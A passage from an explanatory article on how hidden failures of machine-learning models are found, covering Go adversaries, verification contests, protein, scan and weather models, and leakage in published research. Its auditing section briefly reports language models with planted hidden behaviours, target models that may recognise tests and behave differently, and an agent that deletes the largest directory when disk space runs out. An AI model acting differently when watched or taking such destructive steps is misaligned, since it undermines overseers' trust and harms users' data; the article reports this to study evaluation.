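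Suresh and Guttag would call this measurement bias. Under the working test, whether the data are biased depends on what the labels are supposed to record. If it is illness, the labels are systematically wrong and the data are biased, but if it is costs, every label is right and the hospital has chosen the wrong objective. If the distant group gets less treatment because of discrimination, the costs also reflect that discrimination, and the data are biased on either reading. In every case, the hospital needs a better measure of illness, because more cost records will not solve the problem.

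## How are hidden failures found?

The CoinRun agent seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved the coin somewhere else. Finding a hidden failure takes an input that triggers it and some way to recognise that the output is wrong. One such input proves that the failure exists, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model never fails, because that claim covers every possible input. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour pictures of just 32 by 32 pixels, so nobody can check them all.

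### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all cases. If n test cases are independent random draws, the chance that the model passes every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

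The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose a dangerous position arises in one Go game in a thousand. A run of 1,000 random games will miss it about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000). Testers who find it may conclude that it hardly matters. But an opponent who knows about it can aim for it in every game, and the program could then lose them all. By playing more random games, testers would only estimate the original 0.1% more precisely.

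The answers in a test set can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks for AI agents. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects. Some made a task impossible to solve, and others caused the grader to reject correct solutions.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can also change the conditions deliberately, as researchers did when they moved the coin, pixelated photographs or recoloured one Go stone. Some of these tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. If a change should make no difference but the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Because only one thing has changed, the test also helps locate the cause.

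The drawback is that somebody has to think of the change. Passing one such test is also weak evidence that a model will pass the next, as D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests showed.

### Searching for the worst case

Researchers can search for failures directly, using gradient attacks or training an adversary against a fixed victim model. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, since anyone with the same model can check the input or replay the game. An unsuccessful attack, however, may only mean that the search got stuck. A gradient attack increases the loss from its starting point, and it can stop at a local maximum even when a much higher one exists elsewhere.

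A yearly contest gives some idea of how much a simple search can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on programs that try either to find an input that makes a network break a stated rule or to prove that no such input exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses gradient search, found 1,007 of these inputs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple taking part in 17 sets of problems and the winner in 24. One set, SoundnessBench, includes failures that its makers planted where gradient search would have trouble finding them.

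Training an adversary has the same limitation, and it is hard to know when to stop. The original KataGo adversary's breakthrough came so late that a tester with a smaller budget might have stopped and reported that the program was robust. Even after nine rounds of attack and defence, a fresh search found a new attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, one adversary induced the defended program to build a large loop containing "bamboo joints", pairs of stones linked across a gap, and then threatened to split them.

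### Comparison with perfect play

An exact solver can find mistakes that no opponent has exploited, whereas an adversary finds positions where a program loses. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a solver for certain Go endgames. In these endgames, safe stones divide the unsettled parts of the board into separate local battles. The solver analyses each battle exactly and combines the results to find the best move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

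They started with 22 published problems in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions that separate the battles more clearly, positions from perfectly played games, and simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a move the solver classed as optimal, averaged over five runs.

| Endgame positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
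|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets were easier, partly because many of their positions had four to ten winning moves instead of one or two. KataGo then played matches against the solver with 500 visits per move. It won 90.8% of the matches that began from the perfect games and all of those that began from the simplified problems. A loss from a winning position proves that KataGo made at least one mistake, whatever it estimated its chances to be.

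More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the stronger network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one modified problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. It gave high estimates to winning and losing moves alike, so the estimates did little to guide the extra search. KataGo also made mistakes in some simple endgames, especially those with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a straightforward capture worth slightly less.

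Half a point rarely decides an ordinary game, so these mistakes are usually less serious than losing a whole loop of stones. Exact solvers for Go exist only for small boards and specially structured endgames, so most of the game can't be checked this way.

### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a chosen region. A simple example is a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

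1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the rule, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at the same time.
2. The verifier splits the region at x = 0.
3. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and the total is again at most 1.
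4. The two halves cover the whole region, so the network obeys the rule.

The best current verifiers calculate tighter bounds, but when the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵.

The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems. The winning program settled 3,164 within the time limits, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Most of the networks were small by current standards. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions had 300 neurons.

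A verifier can try to prove that an image network classifies a picture correctly after any change within a set limit. For many pictures it can't, even when developers train the network specifically to make such proofs possible. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 test pictures per network, with up to 1,000 seconds of computation per picture.

| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Accuracy without changes | Proved | Undecided |
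|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The first network misclassified 16.5% of the unaltered pictures. That leaves about 11% that it classified correctly but could be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most two brightness steps. The wider network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures.

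A proof covers only the stated rule and region. In one set of problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the sentence from 30 numbers. The verifier checks every point in a box that encloses the rewordings the researchers generated. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

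Verifiers also have bugs. In the contest, one entry, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. To catch these errors, the organisers include networks built from logic puzzles whose answers they already know. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round when they run the network. A case very close to the limit can therefore come out differently on another machine.

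### Inspecting models and using models as auditors

Examining a network's internal activity can reveal a possible failure before anyone triggers it, and can help explain a known one. But the findings are easy to overinterpret. A model may not use information that its activity contains, such as the time of day in the retrained kidney model, and the CoinRun agent's critic was a poor guide to its moves.

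*AuditBench* (2026) tested such methods by planting hidden behaviours in 56 language models and giving an AI investigator various tools for finding them. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies. The most effective of these used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the investigator's results. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted, so it is hard to know how well the same tools would find failures that arose by accident.

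In Petri, a leading auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the users and software in it, a target model responds, and a judge model assesses the response (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). The results can depend on the background material the auditor receives, and the target may recognise the test and behave differently. Researchers have begun to use Petri to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but the frequency in the auditor's scenarios would match the frequency in ordinary use only if the scenarios resembled ordinary use.

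Another automated method starts from failures that have already occurred. *ProbeAgent* (November 2026) groups an agent's failures by cause and uses explanations of those failures to write new tests that a computer can run. These tests search for related failures, but they can miss some.

Models are not yet good at spotting where a long piece of work went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs out of disk space and clears the largest directory it can find. When asked to find an agent's first mistake, frontier models succeeded in fewer than a third of runs, and larger models did no better. The paper proposes a small, specialised checker instead. Final results can hide such mistakes, and standard checks such as unit tests can miss them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of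 agents working on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 of these silent failures.

### Reports from use

Public use tests a system far more times than a laboratory can, but it reveals only the failures that people encounter and notice. KataGo has been publicly available since 2019, and Husna and Müller describe it as very widely used for study by amateurs and professionals. Researchers exposed its weakness with loops only in late 2022, after training an adversarial program to look for flaws. Ordinary players seldom ran into the problem. Someone reviewing a game with KataGo would have seen it rate the loop as safe and had little reason to doubt a program much stronger than any person.

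Reports of incidents on the road exposed a problem with Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

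Waymo had already paused these rides after similar incidents in May and made changes before resuming them, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. The incidents alone are not enough to identify the technical cause, because a coverage gap, a distribution shift or an ordinary programming error could each produce the same behaviour.

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a separate research body, found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million miles.

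The crash record can be accurate and the regulator's concern justified, because entering a closure without hitting anything does not count as a crash. The human figures in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways, and the data end more than four months before the November incidents.

An average over many miles can also hide differences between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that San Francisco had the smallest reduction in crash rate in the insurance institute's study, 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The two analyses measure different things, so which city looks best can depend on the measure.

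The number of closures a car has met is better evidence of how it handles them than the number of miles it has driven. If a million miles included only ten closures and the car handled all ten correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at closures would still be 26%. Even that bound assumes the ten outcomes were independent, but cars running the same software may repeat one another's mistakes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from past years may not show how its current cars perform.

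## How do these errors appear in models of proteins, scans and weather?

Models of proteins, scans and weather do well on ordinary tests, often better than the methods they replace. Researchers in these fields have found cases where the models go wrong by using something they already knew about the right answer, from chemistry, mathematics or records of past storms.

### Molecules that stay in a ruined pocket

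A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, and a small molecule that attaches this way is called a ligand. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict how the two fit together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's structure. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position, averaged over its atoms.

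On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 succeeds about 81% of the time when it has to find the pocket itself, compared with 38% for DiffDock, the previous best program. When researchers specify the pocket, it succeeds over 93% of the time, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, an older physics-based program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether models like AlphaFold 3 respond correctly when the chemistry changes.

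Researchers started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three altered versions of the protein's sequence, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and gave them to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each binding pocket.

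| Change to the pocket | Effect | Simulated chance that ATP is in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61% |
| All 11 become glycine, the smallest amino acid | Removes the side chains that held the ATP | 42% |
| All 11 become phenylalanine | Fills the pocket with bulky, oily groups | 0% |
| Each becomes a very different amino acid | Alters the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0% |

With glycine, all four models left the ATP in much the same position, but this is weak evidence of a fault because the simulation often kept it there too. The other two changes are a much better test. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put the ATP entirely inside it, and the other two models kept it nearby. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. With the very different amino acids, the models again put the ATP in its old place.

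The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. But the three models that could place a ligand in MEK1, a protein absent from their training data, also barely moved it when the pocket changed. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among those with confidence scores above 80 out of 100, it put the ligand in the measured position in 78% of cases before the changes and in 42% to 52% afterwards.

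According to Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, AlphaFold 3's developers reported in 2024 that the model can invent structures in disordered parts of a protein, where low confidence scores can warn the user. A researcher who relied on that warning would have missed many of the misplaced ligands, because the model had given them high confidence scores.

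Masters and colleagues suggest that the cause is the information the models receive. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and use their sequences and structures as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids in a chain of about 300 may hardly affect the search, so the network gets nearly the same guide as before.

The tests are limited because natural mutations rarely replace a whole pocket at once, and because the models always return a position for the ligand, so they could not predict that it would not bind. A model that moves the ligand is also not necessarily following physics. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, Chai-1 moved it out of its pocket after the first one. They describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one added group and 6% with two.

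The paper calls the altered inputs adversarial examples, but the changes were large and did not come from a search for ways to fool a particular model. The failure is better described as a distribution shift combined with a shortcut, since overall resemblance to known proteins predicts the right pocket in ordinary tests. It can happen without an attacker, for example when a biologist wants to know whether a mutation stops a drug from binding and the model returns the drug's original position. Earlier researchers did attack AlphaFold 2, by searching for swaps between similar amino acids that would greatly change the predicted shape. These models can therefore respond too much to a small change and too little to a large one.

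Newer models have not removed the problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 and the more recent Boltz-2 predict how much a single mutation deforms a protein. The two models' predictions correlated about equally well with measurements, but both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that deformed the protein most.

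Some of these errors probably come from gaps in the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that success depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. Sometimes a model never generated the right position, and sometimes it generated it but ranked another higher. The paper attributes these failures to a shortage of data. However, Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and a model's response to disrupted binding pockets, so more examples of successful binding may not be enough. Examples of molecules that fail to bind might help more.

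### Scans with too few measurements

A magnetic resonance scanner records measurements, and a computer works out which picture would have produced them. This is an inverse problem. If the true picture x is a list of N pixel values and the matrix A describes how the scanner measures it, the measurements are y = Ax. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but with fewer than N, different pictures can give identical measurements. The kernel of A is the set of differences between such pictures.

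A neural network can fill in missing parts of a scan by learning what scans usually look like. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in PNAS in 2020), Antun and colleagues found that these networks are typically unstable. An almost invisible change, deliberately chosen to cause errors, could fill the reconstructed image with false detail. A small feature, such as a tumour, could disappear. Some networks produced worse images when given more measurements.

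A picture with two pixels, a and b, shows how this happens. Suppose the scanner measures the total, a + b, and a very faint version of the difference, 0.01 × (a − b). Healthy tissue has the values 5 and 5, which give measurements of 10 and 0. A tumour has the values 9 and 1, which give 10 and 0.08. A method that reconstructs both pictures correctly must turn a change of 0.08 in one measurement into a change of 4 in each pixel. A measurement error of 0.08 can then make a tumour appear in a healthy patient's picture or erase a real one. A method that ignores the faint measurement is stable, but it returns 5 and 5 for everybody and misses every tumour.

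*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, proves a general version of this result. Take any two pictures, x and x′, and any reconstruction method that magnifies a change in the measurements by at most a factor of L. Then

distance between x and x′ ≤ error on x + error on x′ + L × distance between Ax and Ax′

The inequality holds because the distance between two pictures can't exceed the length of a path through their reconstructions. In the example, the pictures are about 5.7 apart and their measurements 0.08 apart. If L is 10, the two errors must add up to at least 4.9. A method needs an L of at least 71 to get both pictures exactly right.

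The inequality applies to every method, including those that use no neural network. Older methods typically rely on a general assumption, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and give up some detail to stay stable. A network trained on many scans can often recover finer detail from the same measurements, but if that detail is close to the kernel, the network can only recover it by becoming unstable. Training rewards accuracy on the example scans, so it can make a network less stable even when every scan is genuine and correctly labelled.

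The changes that Antun and colleagues deliberately chose are adversarial examples. The underlying limit comes from the scanner. More training data can improve the network's guess about which picture is likely, but it can't supply measurements that the scanner never took. The failure doesn't require an attacker. *The troublesome kernel* shows that the instability can extend over a region of measurements rather than a few isolated points. Even without noise, if a patient's anatomy is unusual in a way that the scanner barely registers, the network may draw the usual anatomy instead.

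The final version of *The troublesome kernel* appeared in SIAM Review in 2025. Later work has tried to calculate how accurate any method could be for a given set of measurements. In the two-pixel example, if the scanner measured only the total, the healthy and diseased pictures would give the same measurement, and any single answer would be at least 2.8 away from one of them. Gottschling and a different group of colleagues published computable bounds on accuracy in *Average kernel sizes* (2025). *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) also studies these limits, along with provable ways to assess hallucinations. A hospital could use such bounds to determine when a faster scan leaves out too much, but not to recover the missing information.

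### Forecasts steered by altered observations

AI weather models learn from decades of records how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. They start from an estimate of the current weather on a global grid, predict the next step and use that prediction to make the following one. Google's GenCast does this many times with different random choices to produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. It was more accurate on average than the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

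In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) adapted the usual gradient attack to GenCast. GenCast starts each step from random noise and refines it 40 times, a calculation too long to trace backwards. The researchers therefore approximated it with two refinements at randomly chosen noise levels and improved their attack over 50 rounds.

They picked 100 cities and tried to produce a false forecast of extreme weather for each by altering the gridded data from two days earlier. The changes could increase the noise in the data by at most 0.25% of its usual error, which they estimated to be less than one satellite's influence. The table gives averages across the cities.

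| Target | Extra noise needed for an extreme forecast | Change in the forecast at 0.25% | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The detection figures apply to attacks just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast, and to a defender who knows exactly how much noise to expect. The attack could also hide real events. In forecasts, Imgrund and colleagues moved Hurricane Katrina's path away from New Orleans and removed the rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to South Asia in 2020.

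A real attack would be harder. Imgrund and colleagues had GenCast's weights, and they changed the finished grid instead of the satellite readings that go into it. Forecasters also issue new predictions as fresh data arrive, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception. The researchers reported the weakness to GenCast's developers. They also considered checking extreme forecasts against a physics-based model, but if an attack hid a storm, the forecast would not look extreme and nobody would check it.

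*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) and *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also showed that small changes to the input can steer AI forecasts. By contrast, *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) found that another AI model kept the structure of its forecast under large random changes to its input.

Sensitivity alone doesn't prove that a weather model is wrong, because the real atmosphere also magnifies small differences. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that made a weather model turn it west like Hurricane Sandy. They treat the result as a storm that could have happened and suggest using such storms for emergency planning. To separate a model's faults from real chaos, researchers could give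 the same altered data to a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues attacked only GenCast, so it is still unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI models. But a rise of 24.6 °C within two days from such a small change is hard to attribute to the atmosphere alone.

These attacks use adversarial examples, which are unlikely to occur by accident. GenCast's forecasts are usually good even though ordinary errors in the data are much larger than the attackers' changes.

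### Storms stronger than any in the training set

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. A kind of storm that occurs on average once in 200 years has an 83% chance of being absent from 37 years of perfect records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by removing strong storms from the training data.

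The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, which removed a quarter of the data. For a third version, they removed the same amount at random from periods without such storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

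The versions whose training data included strong storms forecast these 20 fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms usually stopped strengthening a storm at about the greatest intensity in its training data. If a storm was already stronger than that at the start of the forecast, this version predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Yet all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the difference did not show up in the usual scores.

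This coverage test used real storms, and nobody altered the inputs to fool the model. The same failure could happen in ordinary use whenever a storm exceeds anything in the record.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from one region can partly make up for a lack of them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed these storms from the training data only for the western Pacific or only for the North Atlantic, the model predicted Category 5 storms in that region much better than a version trained without strong tropical cyclones from any region. Some storms outside the tropics had equally low pressure, but training on them did not help, probably because they draw their energy from different processes.

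### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models for the same weakness. They collected heat, cold and wind records for each grid point and calendar month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. Most of the AI models they tested beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on average, but the physics-based forecast predicted the records better at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

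In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in that study produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and there is a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C. Even if a model has these probabilities exactly right, its best forecast by squared error is 37.8 °C, which misses the record. A physics-based run simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach 42 °C.

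Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using land temperatures from 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
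| ECMWF, physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with statistical adjustment | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

This is good evidence against a general claim that AI models can't forecast record heat, although it covers only one year and one kind of extreme. It is also compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, because a temperature that breaks the record for one place and month can be familiar from another place, and a model may be able to transfer what it learned there. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case in which the AI model GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well.

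The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the first several days of their forecasts.

Part of this error comes from biased data. The global weather records used for training are too coarse to capture a cyclone's peak winds, so they consistently understate them. Those values are wrong labels under the working test. But they can't explain the failure in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of record for training and testing.

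Google DeepMind's developers have since added better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and on expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model. The developers say these results challenge the view that machine learning is bad at predicting extremes. The results show that a model can learn about rare storms when it has enough accurate examples, but they don't test how it performs on a storm stronger than any in its training data.

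### Biological effects that do not exist

*Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) warns that generative AI could lead biologists to "discover" effects that don't exist. The paper, which Öz reported on in August 2026, is an opinion article from January and contains no experiment. "Omics" means the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. A language model's invented facts are often easy to check, but even an expert may be unable to tell an invented pattern in thousands of gene measurements from an odd but genuine one.

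Burger explains that the risk arises because a generative model has to produce varied examples, whereas a predictive model can output its estimate of the most likely value. Producing varied examples means sampling unusual ones, and no clear boundary separates these from impossible ones. Burger calls the impossible ones hallucinations, extending the word from false statements to false data. They can occur without an attacker and could occur even if the training data were accurate.

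The danger depends on how scientists use the output. When a model suggests a drug candidate that doesn't work, a laboratory test will normally reveal the mistake, though testing takes time and money. But the mistake becomes part of the evidence if scientists use generated values in place of measurements. Burger told Öz that he worries less about wholly invented findings than about real data that a model distorts at some stage of a long analysis.

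One of the ten uses that Burger lists as relatively safe is generating "null" data, which represent what researchers would see if there were no effect. He argues that hallucinations would make these data more varied, so scientists would miss some real effects but would not announce false ones. This holds only if the model's errors do make the data more varied. Suppose a protein's level in healthy people averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and researchers flag any level higher than 95% of the generated data.

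| Standard deviation of the generated data | Cut-off | Healthy people flagged | Patients flagged, if their true average is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 116 | 5% | 91% |
| 20 (too varied) | 133 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 5 (too uniform) | 108 | 21% | 99% |

Burger's argument covers the second row. In the third row, the model has learned the typical level but too little of the natural variation, and about a fifth of healthy people appear abnormal. Older ways of making null data, such as randomly swapping the labels on real samples, avoid this error because they keep the real measurements. Burger's article doesn't compare the accuracy of the two approaches, so we don't know how often generated data would mislead biologists in practice.

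## Why do published machine-learning results fail to hold up?

A scientist can publish an effect that does not exist, even when every measurement is real, if the model was tested incorrectly. One such error is leakage, in which a model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. This inflates its measured accuracy.

### How noise can appear to predict a disease

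Suppose a researcher measures the activity of 10,000 genes in 50 sick people and 50 healthy ones, and none of the genes is related to the disease. With only 100 people, a gene will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with the disease by chance, either positive or negative. Among 10,000 genes, the 20 strongest correlations will all be stronger than about 0.3.

1. The researcher picks the 20 genes that correlate most strongly with the illness in all 100 people.
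2. She splits the people at random into 50 for training and 50 for testing.
3. She trains a simple model that adds up the 20 measurements, reversing the sign of any gene that is less active in the sick people in the training half.
4. She tests the model on the other half and finds that it is right about 94% of the time.

On new patients, the model would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its test score was inflated because step 1 used the diagnoses of the people in the test half. She chose genes that happened to correlate with the illness across the whole sample, so they also correlate with it in the test half. On each chosen gene, sick people average about 0.33 standard deviations above the mean and healthy people 0.33 below. Over 20 genes, this puts each group's average total about 6.6 from zero, with a standard deviation of only about 4.2, so few people fall on the wrong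 side of zero. If she had split the data first and chosen the genes from the training half alone, the test would have shown about 50% accuracy.

The data in this example are accurate and the sample is fair, so biased data did not cause the error. A larger sample would reduce the error by shrinking chance correlations. With 10,000 people, the same procedure would give an accuracy of about 56%.

### Hundreds of affected papers

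Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, studied research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They found 22 reviews in which researchers had documented errors in such work in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and leakage was a problem in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound because different fields use different names for the same mistakes, which made a systematic search difficult, and because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers and not the code.

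By May 2024, the list of papers affected by leakage in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648, across 30 fields. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers that predicted legal decisions or similar outcomes, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. These figures can't be combined into an error rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in Nature that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage.

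Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A researcher reports accuracy on the training examples |
| Preparing training and test data together | Copying rare cases to balance a dataset before splitting it, so copies land in both parts |
| Choosing variables on all the data | The 20 genes above |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both parts |
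| A variable that gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Testing on the past | A model meant to forecast trains on data from after the test period |
| Related cases in both parts | Tissue images from one patient appear in both, but the claim is about new patients |
| A skewed test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

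The last type is a form of biased data, but the bias is in the test data. The others can occur even with a perfectly representative sample.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked how removing the leakage changes a finding. Several political scientists had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability. The complex models included random forests, which combine many decision trees. A search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data.

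Four of the 12 papers contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All had appeared in leading journals. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in. If a program fills gaps using patterns across all the variables, including whether a war broke out, the filled-in values contain information about the outcome. The fourth paper used variables that stood in for the outcome.

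After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale that measures how reliably a model ranks cases of war above cases of peace. The researchers' procedure caused these errors. Leakage also affected logistic regression, but the errors were worse with the complex models because they could fit the false patterns more closely.

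Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of them reported a score of 0.85 on the same scale for a model whose test data included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four it had reportedly beaten.

A failure of this kind shows that the evidence for a claim is weaker than it looked, though the claim may still be true. In their view, it isn't a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan says he has made several such errors in his own work.

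### The comparison with psychology

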